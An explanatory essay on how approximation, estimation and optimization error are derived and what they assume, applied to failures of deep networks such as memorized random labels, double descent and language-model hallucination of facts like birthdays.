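# Approximation, estimation and optimization error as explanations of failures in deployed deep models

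## The three error terms and what they assume

A trained model usually makes more mistakes than the best possible predictor would. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how a computer can infer a general rule from examples, splits this excess error into three parts. Approximation error arises when the family of models is too limited to contain the best predictor. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a finite number of examples. Optimization error arises because training rarely finds the best fit to those examples.

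Deep neural networks are models with many layers of simple computing units, whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers describe the failures of deployed networks in quite different words. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact, an image classifier may rely on the background, or a game-playing agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. Whether the three error terms can account for such failures depends on what they measure and what must be true for those measurements to be useful.

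### Risk and the best possible predictor

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the standard setting. A learner receives pairs of an input and its correct output, such as an email and the label "spam" or "not spam". An unknown probability distribution P, called the training distribution, generates these pairs independently of one another.

A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how wrong it is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The population risk of a predictor f, written R(f), is its average loss over P. With the simple loss, this is the error rate on all the email that P could produce, including email not yet written. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training examples.

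Even with complete knowledge of P, the risk would usually be above zero, because people mislabel some emails and some inputs don't determine the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's gender from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 meters tall are men, any guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time. The Bayes predictor picks the more probable label for every input, which gives it the lowest possible population risk. A trained model's excess risk is its population risk minus that of the Bayes predictor.

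A developer fixes an architecture, and training adjusts its weights. The model class is the set of all functions the architecture can compute as its weights vary. The best function in the class is the one with the lowest population risk, and the empirical-risk minimizer is the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. These two functions usually differ because a finite sample doesn't match the population exactly, and training may return a function different from both.

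### The derivation, with numbers

The decomposition takes one line of algebra. Start with the excess risk, then subtract and add back the risk of the empirical-risk minimizer (ERM below) and the risk of the best function in the class:

R(trained) − R(Bayes) = [R(trained) − R(ERM)] + [R(ERM) − R(best in class)] + [R(best in class) − R(Bayes)]

The first bracket is the optimization error, the second is the estimation error, and the third is the approximation error. The intermediate risks cancel, so the equation holds for any loss function and any two intermediate functions. Its usefulness therefore depends entirely on which two functions are chosen.

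Take an invented spam filter with these error rates on P:

| Function | Error rate | Gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor | 2% | |
| Best function in the model class | 3% | 1 point: approximation error |
| Empirical-risk minimizer | 7% | 4 points: estimation error |
| Trained model | 8% | 1 point: optimization error |

The excess risk is 6 points, and 4 of them come from having too few examples. Someone who knew these numbers would collect more email before buying a larger model or a longer training run. The scheme is appealing because each term seems to have its own remedy.

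Suppose the developer stops training early and gets a model with an error rate of 6%. The optimization error is 6 − 7, or −1 point. It can be negative because the empirical-risk minimizer is the best function on the training examples, but not necessarily on P. Say the minimizer matches every training label, including the annotator's mistakes, while the early-stopped model disagrees with 2% of the labels. If most of those labels are wrong, ignoring them helps on new email. Rosenberg's New York University lecture slides, *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018), and SLDS LMU's university course, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, also note that optimization error can be negative.

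The other two terms cannot be negative, because no function has a lower error rate on P than the Bayes predictor, and none in the class has a lower one than the best function in it. The early-stopped model is still in the class, so its error rate cannot drop below 3%, and the optimization error cannot fall below minus 4 percentage points. A negative optimization error therefore always cancels part of the estimation error. An engineer who took "optimization error" to mean a defect and trained this filter all the way to the minimum would raise its error rate.

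Bias and variance describe what happens when someone retrains a model on many fresh samples. Bias measures how far the average prediction lies from the Bayes predictor, and variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, prove that this decomposition differs from the one into approximation, estimation and optimization error. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance, and optimization error is part of variance. In their experiment on synthetic data, the bias of decision trees (models that classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits) fell to zero beyond a depth of six while the approximation error stayed above zero, so zero bias did not mean that the model class was rich enough.

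### From two terms to three

*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) traces the theory to a three-page paper that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1968. The ordinary law of large numbers guarantees that the error rate of one fixed function on a large sample will be close to its true error rate. Learning needs a stronger guarantee, because training picks a function after looking at the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out when the guarantee holds for all functions in a class at once. Brown and Ali credit the split into approximation and estimation error to the pair's 1974 book.

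In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), Vapnik bounded the true error rate by the training error plus a margin. The margin shrinks as examples accumulate and grows with the capacity of the class of functions, which Vapnik measured by the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Choosing a class is therefore a trade-off, because a class with more capacity can fit the training data better but has a larger margin. Vapnik advised arranging classes in order of capacity and picking the one with the lowest sum of training error and margin.

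Vapnik illustrated this with handwritten and printed digits from a US Postal Service database, a laboratory benchmark with 9,709 training examples. A five-layer network trained only to minimize its training error misread 5.1% of the test digits. Two methods that limited the capacity of the same architecture reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95%. A version that fitted functions locally reached 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

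This picture leaves out computing time, which Bottou and Bousquet added in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007). They reasoned that because the empirical risk only approximates the population risk, minimizing it to ten decimal places makes little sense. They let the training algorithm stop once its empirical risk is within a tolerance, ρ, of the minimum, and added a third term, the optimization error, to account for the error this introduces.

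They then formulated learning as the problem of choosing the size of the class, the number of examples and the tolerance to minimize the sum of the three errors, within limits on the number of examples and computing time. A larger class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error and takes longer to train. More examples lower estimation error but also increase training time. A looser tolerance shortens training but typically raises optimization error.

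The trade-off among the three errors depends on whether the number of examples or the computing time limits training. When examples are the limit, training can run until optimization error is negligible, which leaves only the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet call this small-scale learning. In large-scale learning, where time is the limit, a rough fit to many examples can beat a precise fit to few, which changes the algorithm an engineer should prefer.

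Stochastic gradient descent computes each weight update from one randomly chosen example, while ordinary gradient descent uses the entire training set. To bring the training error within ρ of its minimum, the stochastic method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, while ordinary gradient descent needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of 1/ρ. But each stochastic step takes little computation, and the number of training examples does not appear in the leading term of the method's running time. Bottou and Bousquet calculated how long each method needs to bring the excess risk within ε of a multiple of the approximation error, and found that the worst optimizers they studied got there fastest. The time grows like 1/ε for the stochastic method and at least that fast, with an extra logarithmic factor, for ordinary gradient descent.

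Their experiments support this. In Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, the later book-chapter version, they trained a linear classifier on 781,265 news documents. The standard solver SVMLight took 23,642 seconds and stochastic gradient descent took 1.4 seconds, and both ended with a test error of 6.02%. Bottou's software page, *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, reports a second benchmark, splitting sentences into phrases. Averaged stochastic gradient descent reached a worse training objective than a conventional optimizer, 9204 against 9042, but scored slightly higher on the test set, 93.79% against 93.74%. The difference is too small to prove a negative optimization error, but the conventional optimizer's closer fit to the training data clearly did not improve test accuracy.

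Bottou and Bousquet derived their running times for models that are linear in their weights and have a convex training objective, which rules out getting stuck in a poor local minimum. They also held the model class fixed, and so set approximation error aside. Deep networks are not linear in their weights and their objectives are not convex, so the proof that a rough optimizer learns well does not carry over to them. The three-term equation still holds, since it is only algebra.

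### Two quantities called optimization error

Some of the literature defines optimization error differently, and the difference matters when a term is negative. Bottou and Bousquet define it as how much higher the trained model's population risk, measured on P, is than that of the empirical-risk minimizer. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of deep learning theory, compares the two models' empirical risk, measured on the training examples. That gap can never be negative, because nothing in the class has a lower empirical risk than the minimizer.

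In the spam example, the early-stopped filter gets 2% of its training emails wrong and the minimizer gets none wrong. The optimization error is minus 1 point in Bottou and Bousquet's sense, because stopping early helped on new email, and plus 2 points in the sense of Jiao and colleagues, because it left some training emails misclassified. From here on, optimization error means the gap in population risk unless stated otherwise.

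Jiao and colleagues also replace estimation error with a cruder quantity, the largest difference between population and empirical risk for any function in the class. With these definitions the three terms no longer add up to the excess risk. They give only a ceiling:

excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × (largest difference) + gap in empirical risk

The upper bound can be far above the true excess risk. In the example, the minimizer has an error rate of 0% on the training set and 7% on P, so the largest difference is at least 7 points. The right-hand side is then at least 1 + 14 + 2 = 17 points, while the true excess risk of the early-stopped filter is 4 points. Theorists accept this gap because they can often prove something about the right-hand side, whereas the exact terms depend on functions that nobody can find. But the largest term in such a bound is not necessarily the source of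 most of a model's error.

Optimization error is also the one that theory has handled least well for deep networks. Jiao and colleagues explain that many analyses set it to zero and study a perfect minimizer without considering how to compute it. Training can reach a point where the weights stop changing but the empirical risk is still well above its minimum. The review presents guarantees that cover all three errors together for a special architecture of many parallel subnetworks and a particular training method.

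### What an engineer can measure

An engineer can compute the trained model's empirical risk exactly and get a good estimate of its population risk from held-out examples drawn from P. The other three risks in the decomposition normally can't be measured. The Bayes risk and the risk of the best function in the class both depend on P, which is unknown. The third is the risk of the empirical-risk minimizer, which is often impossible to find for a deep network.

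One-sided bounds are still possible. If the loss is never negative, the gap in empirical risk can't exceed the training loss, so a model with a training loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above the minimum. Comparisons between models also help. If training the same architecture on more data lowers the spam filter's error rate from 8% to 5%, the class contains a function with an error rate of 5%, so estimation and optimization together account for at least 3 points of the original excess risk. The comparison can't determine how much each contributed to those 3 points.

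Rosenberg shows how stubborn this is with a toy problem in which everything about P is known. Points fall evenly on a square. Those on one side of the diagonal are orange with probability 0.9, those on the other side with probability 0.1, so the Bayes error is 10%. Rosenberg fits decision trees of increasing depth:

| Tree depth | Training examples | Approximation error (points) | Estimation plus optimization error (points) | Error rate |
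|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 14.4% |
| 6 | 1,024 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 16.2% |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 12.1% |

(The small discrepancies are due to rounding.) The results show the classical trade-off. Deeper trees reduce the approximation error, but past depth four the other errors grow faster than it shrinks. With eight times as much data, the deep tree becomes the best. Rosenberg reports estimation and optimization error only as a sum. Separating them would require the tree with the lowest possible training error, which the tree-fitting algorithm does not necessarily find.

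Developers of language models get around the problem by training many models and fitting a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modeled the loss of a network with N weights, trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

and estimated the five constants from their training runs. E stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which plays the role of the Bayes risk. The second term is the cost of a finite model. The third covers both the finite sample and the finite number of training steps, so estimation and optimization end up in one sum again. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) traces the formula back to Bottou and Bousquet, and describes it as inspired by classical upper bounds. That is a fair description, since the terms are fitted trends and nobody has measured them separately.

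The formula has still been useful. Minimizing it under a fixed computing budget is a version of Bottou and Bousquet's budget problem. Hoffmann and colleagues used this fit and two other methods to conclude that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using as much computation as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, but on about four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while Gopher scored 60.0%. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same form to diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, and again finds that data and model size should grow at about the same rate. The classical terms work for deciding how to spend a training budget, but that decision concerns average loss on text like the training text, and failures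 in deployment often involve something else.

### Four assumptions

The algebra relating the three error terms holds under any conditions, but using the terms to explain failures in deployment requires four further assumptions, all easy to overlook.

The three error terms assume that training and deployment share one distribution, P. In Vapnik's formulation, examples are drawn from a distribution that is "fixed but unknown", and von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that the standard theory has no notion of time. The mismatch can also exist from the start. In their drug discovery example, chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labeled compounds do not represent the ones a model will later judge. Let Q be the deployment distribution, the inputs and correct outputs that a model meets in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. All three terms are differences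 in risk over P, so a model can have small values for each and still do badly on Q. Accounting for the shift requires a further term.

The three error terms assume that the loss and the recorded labels express what people want. They are defined only after someone has chosen the distribution and the loss, and the Bayes predictor is the best possible function only according to that loss and those labels. If annotators consistently mark a newsletter as spam when its readers want it, the Bayes predictor deletes it and has zero excess risk. *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory*, a 2021 lecture on the blog Windows on Theory, describes machine learning as a series of "leaky pipelines" in which developers want good performance in the wild, settle for a benchmark, and then train on a proxy loss because they cannot optimize the benchmark directly.

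The minimizers have to be unique. Bottou and Bousquet assume "for simplicity" that the Bayes predictor, the best function in the class and the empirical-risk minimizer are each a single function. The assumption is strong for the empirical-risk minimizer because, as Brown and Ali note, two functions can tie for the lowest empirical risk and still differ in population risk. Suppose that a second spam filter also labels every training email correctly, but has an error rate of 5% on P, where the first has 7%. The estimation error is then 2 points or 4, depending on which filter one calls "the" minimizer, and the optimization error shifts by the same 2 points in the other direction. Such ties are common with large networks, some of which can fit even randomly labeled training sets. None of the three terms measures the training procedure's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it return one of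 the tied functions rather than another.

The last assumption is that only average risk matters. A filter with an error rate of 8% might get 8% of every kind of email wrong. Another filter with the same error rate might handle 90% of email perfectly and get 80% of the rest wrong. If the rest were all the messages written in one language, the second filter would be unusable for people who write in that language. Yet both filters have the same population risk and the same excess risk, and if they come from the same model class and training set, they also have the same three error terms.

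## What the terms mean when a network can fit any training set

When several models fit the training set perfectly, as the two spam filters do, the split between estimation and optimization error is undetermined. Such ties are unavoidable for many deep networks because these networks have enough weights to fit any labels, right or wrong.

### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how far this goes on CIFAR-10, a laboratory benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers on the result, leaving the training settings unchanged. The photographs now held no clue to their labels, so a network could fit them only by memorizing. These are the results for a small version of the Inception network,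 with about 1.65 million weights:

| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 labels right. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the randomly assigned labels. Networks could fit CIFAR-10 labels even when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels.

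Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain the good result with true labels, because the 85.75% comes from a run without any. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised accuracy only to 89.05%. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with it and 59.80% without, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

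Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

The margin in Vapnik's bound depends on the capacity of the class and the number of examples, which were the same in both runs. The margin is therefore the same for both networks, and if it is wide enough for the one that gets 90% of new images wrong, it is too wide to be useful for the one that gets 14% wrong.

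The exact error terms behave differently from the bound. If new photographs also received random labels, every classifier, including the Bayes predictor, would be wrong 90% of the time. The memorizing network would therefore have no excess risk, and all three terms would be zero. The 90-point difference between its training error and its population error is a generalization gap, not estimation error. Much of the debate about deep networks concerns this gap.

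### Which perfect fit?

In a small example, the true rule is y = x₁ and the only training example is x = (1, 1) with y = 1. The learner can choose any linear rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the example perfectly.

If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the population squared error of a rule is (1 − w₁)² + w₂². The true rule is in the class, so the approximation error is zero and the population error of the chosen minimizer is the estimation error. Suppose training returns the weights (0.5, 0.5):

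| Rule taken as "the" minimizer | Training error | Estimation error | Optimization error of the trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.5, the trained rule's actual error. But the estimation error has no upper limit, since (−9, 10) also fits the example and has an error of 200. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) avoids the problem by defining estimation error as the risk of the function training returns minus the risk of the best function in the class. That gives a definite number, but it merges two of the three terms.

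Gradient descent would return (0.5, 0.5) if it started from (0, 0). Each update adds some multiple of the training input (1, 1), so the two weights stay equal until they add up to 1. This is the perfect fit with the smallest norm, or length, at about 0.71, compared with 1 for the other two rules in the table. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and it is the minimum-norm solution.

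This selection is the inductive bias. All the rules fit the data equally well, so neither the data nor the loss function determines which one is selected. Gradient descent reaches the true rule, (1, 0), when it starts from (0.5, −0.5), but reaches (0, 1), the worst rule in the table, when it starts from (−0.5, 0.5).

A small norm does not guarantee a good rule. Recording x₁ in units half as large doubles its numbers. Gradient descent from zero then learns a rule equivalent to 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ in the old units, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.08. Doubling the numbers for x₂ instead raises the error from 0.5 to 1.28. The minimum-norm solution relies more on whichever input has larger numbers, so it does well when that input happens to matter. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images cut the minimum-norm solution's test error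 from 1.2% to 0.6%, although its norm rose from about 220 to 390.

### Double descent

Inductive bias also explains a test-error curve that seems to contradict the classical trade-off. Rosenberg's decision trees got better and then worse as they grew deeper. But in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) enlarged their models well past the point where they fit the training data perfectly, and test error fell a second time, a pattern they called double descent.

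The main experiment used a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training adjusted only the output weights. Training used 10,000 MNIST digits and, when several solutions fit them equally well, selected the one with the smallest norm. As the number of random features grew, test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the best result of the small models.

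At the peak, the model has just enough features to fit the data, so it has to use all of them, including those that have little to do with the digits. With more features, there are many perfect fits to choose from, and some are much smoother than the one at the peak. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 reduced the norm from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

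A larger class therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger estimation error. That half of the classical trade-off holds for the worst function that fits the data, but training doesn't have to pick that function.

The remedy of collecting more data can also backfire. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) fixes the number of weights and varies the number of examples instead. Take a linear rule with 100 weights whose squared length is 1, standard normal inputs, and label noise with a variance of 0.25. For the minimum-norm solution the expected excess squared error works out as

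(1 − n/100) + 0.25n/(99 − n) for n below 99 examples, and 25/(n − 101) for n above 101.

The excess error is 0.76 with 50 examples, 2.6 with 90 (worse than always predicting zero), and 0.25 with 200. The error rises at 90 because 90 is too close to 100, but an engineer who went from 50 examples to 90 would conclude that more data does not help.

It is doubtful how often this matters in practice, because the evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes deep-network experiments in which researchers deliberately mislabeled 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including the Chinchilla study. Belkin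 and colleagues themselves thought the classical curve was a better guide for ImageNet, where a perfect fit might take about a billion weights, more than many networks of the time had.

### The limits of uniform convergence

Vapnik's margin covers every function in the class at once, a guarantee called uniform convergence. After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to save this guarantee by shrinking the class. Training never returns most of the functions a network could compute, so they considered only networks whose weights stay small or close to their starting values.

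Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked two such bounds on MNIST by training five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on training sets of different sizes. By their fitted trends, ten times as much data cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value but made the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved farther from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. Each update in these runs used a single example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

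They then proved that in some cases even the best choice of class does not help. In their simplest case, a few numbers in each input determine the correct label and thousands of others are noise. One step of gradient descent on a linear rule learns the right weights for the informative numbers, but it also adds a small amount of the noise from every training example to the other weights. The noise in new inputs is unrelated to the noise in those weights and has almost no effect, so the rule is nearly always right.

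If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the rule gets every example wrong. The reversed set is as probable a sample as the original, and a uniform guarantee has to hold for every function that training might return on every typical sample, so it must also cover this rule on the reversed set. Even if the class contains only functions that training would return, all with an error rate below some tiny ε, the bound on the gap is therefore at least 1 − ε.

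Nagarajan and Kolter reproduced the effect with a two-layer network of 100,000 units that learned to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point.

The two researchers state the limits of their result. It concerns two-sided bounds, which treat a model that does better than expected like one that does worse, and it doesn't rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) also gets around the result by comparing the trained predictor with a similar surrogate, for example one with the noise removed, and applying uniform convergence to the surrogate. This gives a useful bound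 in the linear example after all.

The standard way of proving that estimation and optimization error are small fails here, but the exact error terms are unaffected. In the linear example, the class contains a perfect rule and the trained rule has an error below ε, so estimation and optimization error together are below ε.

### Rescuing the terms

The norm-based analyses that Jiao and colleagues survey come closest to restoring the original scheme. They limit the size of the weights instead of their number, so a network can be arbitrarily wide and still belong to a class of limited capacity.

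In the two-input example, if the class contains only weight vectors no longer than √0.5, about 0.71, then (0.5, 0.5) is the only perfect fit. But the true rule has length 1, so it is no longer in the class. The best rule in the class is about (0.71, 0), with an error of 0.09. The trained rule's error of 0.5 now divides into 0.09 of approximation error, 0.41 of estimation error and no optimization error.

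Measuring error against a smaller class of functions does make the terms useful again, but their sizes then depend partly on which class the theorist chooses. The same trained rule now has an approximation error, though nothing about the rule has changed. An engineer who bought a larger model to reduce that error would be wasting money, because the original model could already represent the true rule.

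These analyses also assume that training finds the minimum. The complete analysis in the same review, for parallel subnetworks, does not use the empirical-risk minimizer. It compares the trained network with one constructed to approximate the target. It therefore doesn't matter if several networks tie for the minimum empirical risk, but the analysis no longer has the minimizer that the classical decomposition uses to separate estimation error from optimization error.

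Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had the right tools decades ago. Capacity measures depend on every function in a class. Wilson prefers to keep a very flexible class and add a soft inductive bias, which favors some solutions without ruling any out. One of Wilson's examples is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly, as Zhang and colleagues' networks can.

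An old theorem turns such preferences into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, give every function h in a countable class a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

population risk ≤ empirical risk + √[(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The size of the class does not appear in this bound. One natural choice is to give more weight to functions that fit in a smaller file, roughly 2^(−C) for a file of C bits. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to probability distributions over functions.

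The formula gives different results for the two CIFAR-10 runs. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and for a file of that size the right-hand side exceeds 1 even with zero training error, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee. A network that fit the true labels perfectly and compressed to about 4,000 bits would have an error rate of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Compressing a network that far is hard, but Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes bound of 16.6% for a real CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights.

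Wilson suggests that training finds compressible functions because, in large networks, they occupy more of the space of possible weights. As evidence, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a draw fit the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. If this explanation is right, much of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, though Wilson calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias.

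Sterkenburg and colleagues are skeptical of explanations of this kind. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class to generalization. Newer accounts use "simplicity" to mean a property of one trained model, such as a small norm. They think no theorem connects that property to generalization, and that using the familiar word hides the assumption that the two are connected.

Wilson's bound partly answers this, since it is a theorem about individual functions. However, it holds for any weights π, even badly chosen ones, and is small only if the weights favor a function that also fits the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states that the learner's bias has to align with the data in some way. Whether it does is a fact about the world that the theorem cannot establish. In the two-input example, the choice of units decided whether a small norm helped.

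Wilson's approach bounds the trained model's total risk without dividing the excess into approximation, estimation and optimization error. An engineer can use the bound as evidence that a model will do well on new data from P, but not to decide whether to buy more data or a larger model.

### Replacing them

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) proposes studying training the way physicists study motion, an approach it calls learning mechanics. The approach aims to predict typical behavior accurately rather than provide worst-case guarantees, and it treats weights, data and training settings as parts of one system that researchers can measure at every step.

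The step size affects which minimum training reaches, as well as how fast. When gradient descent uses the whole training set and a step size η, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so when λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Large steps therefore keep training away from sharply curved solutions, which makes the step size part of the inductive bias.

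Simon and colleagues don't present this as a refutation of statistical theory. They accept that networks are biased toward simple functions and want to know how training produces the bias. An answer would let us predict which of the tied minimizers training returns, which the classical scheme leaves open. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows in general how these effects on the path of training shape the final network.

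A harsher criticism is that the classical framework is built around the wrong questions. Some advocates of singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach based on the geometry of the loss, argue that risk discards too much information. For example, two classifiers that are each right half the time can give opposite answers on every input, yet their risks are identical, so comparing risks can't distinguish them. These critics also object that uniform convergence requires worst-case guarantees that no user of a network asked for. They would measure more properties of trained models and calculate what typically happens.

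*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, adds that training a modern network is more like teaching a student a skill than like fitting a curve. Developers often train a network on one task, such as filling in missing words, and use what it has learned for many others, so the network's excess risk on the original task is only an indirect measure of what they care about.

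If these critics are right, the three terms need replacing. But the example of the opposite classifiers is less convincing for better models, because two yes-or-no classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them. The objection is much stronger for inputs that P rarely or never produces, since two accurate models may disagree on all of them.

### Generalizing on P and failing in use

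Nearly all of this dispute is about why networks do well on new data from the training distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption that new examples come from the same distribution, but say this assumption is not what the puzzle is about. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats distribution shift and robustness as questions that approximation, optimization and generalization alone cannot settle.

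Solving the puzzle would therefore not explain most failures of deployed models. The 16.6% guarantee covers new photographs from the CIFAR-10 distribution but not images from a hospital scanner. Even if a theory could predict exactly which perfect fit gradient descent will reach, that function might still be wrong for the task.

The two-input example shows this if we change it so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training distribution. The rules (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) then have the same population risk as well as the same training error, and approximation, estimation and optimization error are all zero whichever rule training returns. If the two inputs become independent in deployment, the rules' errors are again 0, 0.5 and 2, respectively.

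## Failures that fit the three terms: rare facts, letter counting and functions that are hard to train

The classical terms are more likely to explain failures that occur on the training distribution. Chatbots invent birthdays largely because of estimation error. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s confused "his" with "her" because of approximation error. Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, rarely learn to tell whether a long string of bits contains an even number of ones, which is an almost pure case of optimization error.

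### Inventing birthdays

In May 2025, researchers used the DeepSeek app to ask the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They prove that the resulting model, called a base model, should make false statements even if everything in the training text is true. A journal version appeared in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

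A model could avoid making false statements by answering every question with "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from the training set. But a model that did either would predict new text poorly, and predicting new text well is the aim of pretraining, so the proof has to connect false statements to good prediction.

It does this through a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. Half the statements in a test come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are false statements picked at random. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Its answer counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E| and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

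rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is how often the base model generates a false statement, and δ measures its miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the left side as to the test error. The model can also fail by rejecting a valid statement, having given it too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability stays among the statements below the threshold. The valid ones there can receive at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest goes to false statements.

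A model is calibrated here if statements above the threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two shares, so if they are 75% and 70%, δ is 0.05. Pretraining should bring δ close to zero, because a model that gives these statements too much probability overall could lower its loss by scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

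### Facts that appear once

The error rate on the validity test depends on the kind of statement. A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this happens. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next example will be new. If 20 of a collector's 100 butterflies are the only ones of their species in the collection, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species the collector doesn't have.

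The singleton rate, s, is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, N training examples and |E| wrong answers per question, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof, in the supplement to the 2026 article, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. The missing birthdays might therefore as well have been picked after training ended. On those questions the model does no better than a coin toss at the validity test.

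With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the bound works out as follows:

| Training examples | Term for wrong dates (points) | Finite-sample correction (points) | Lower bound on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 32.9 | none |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19.3% |

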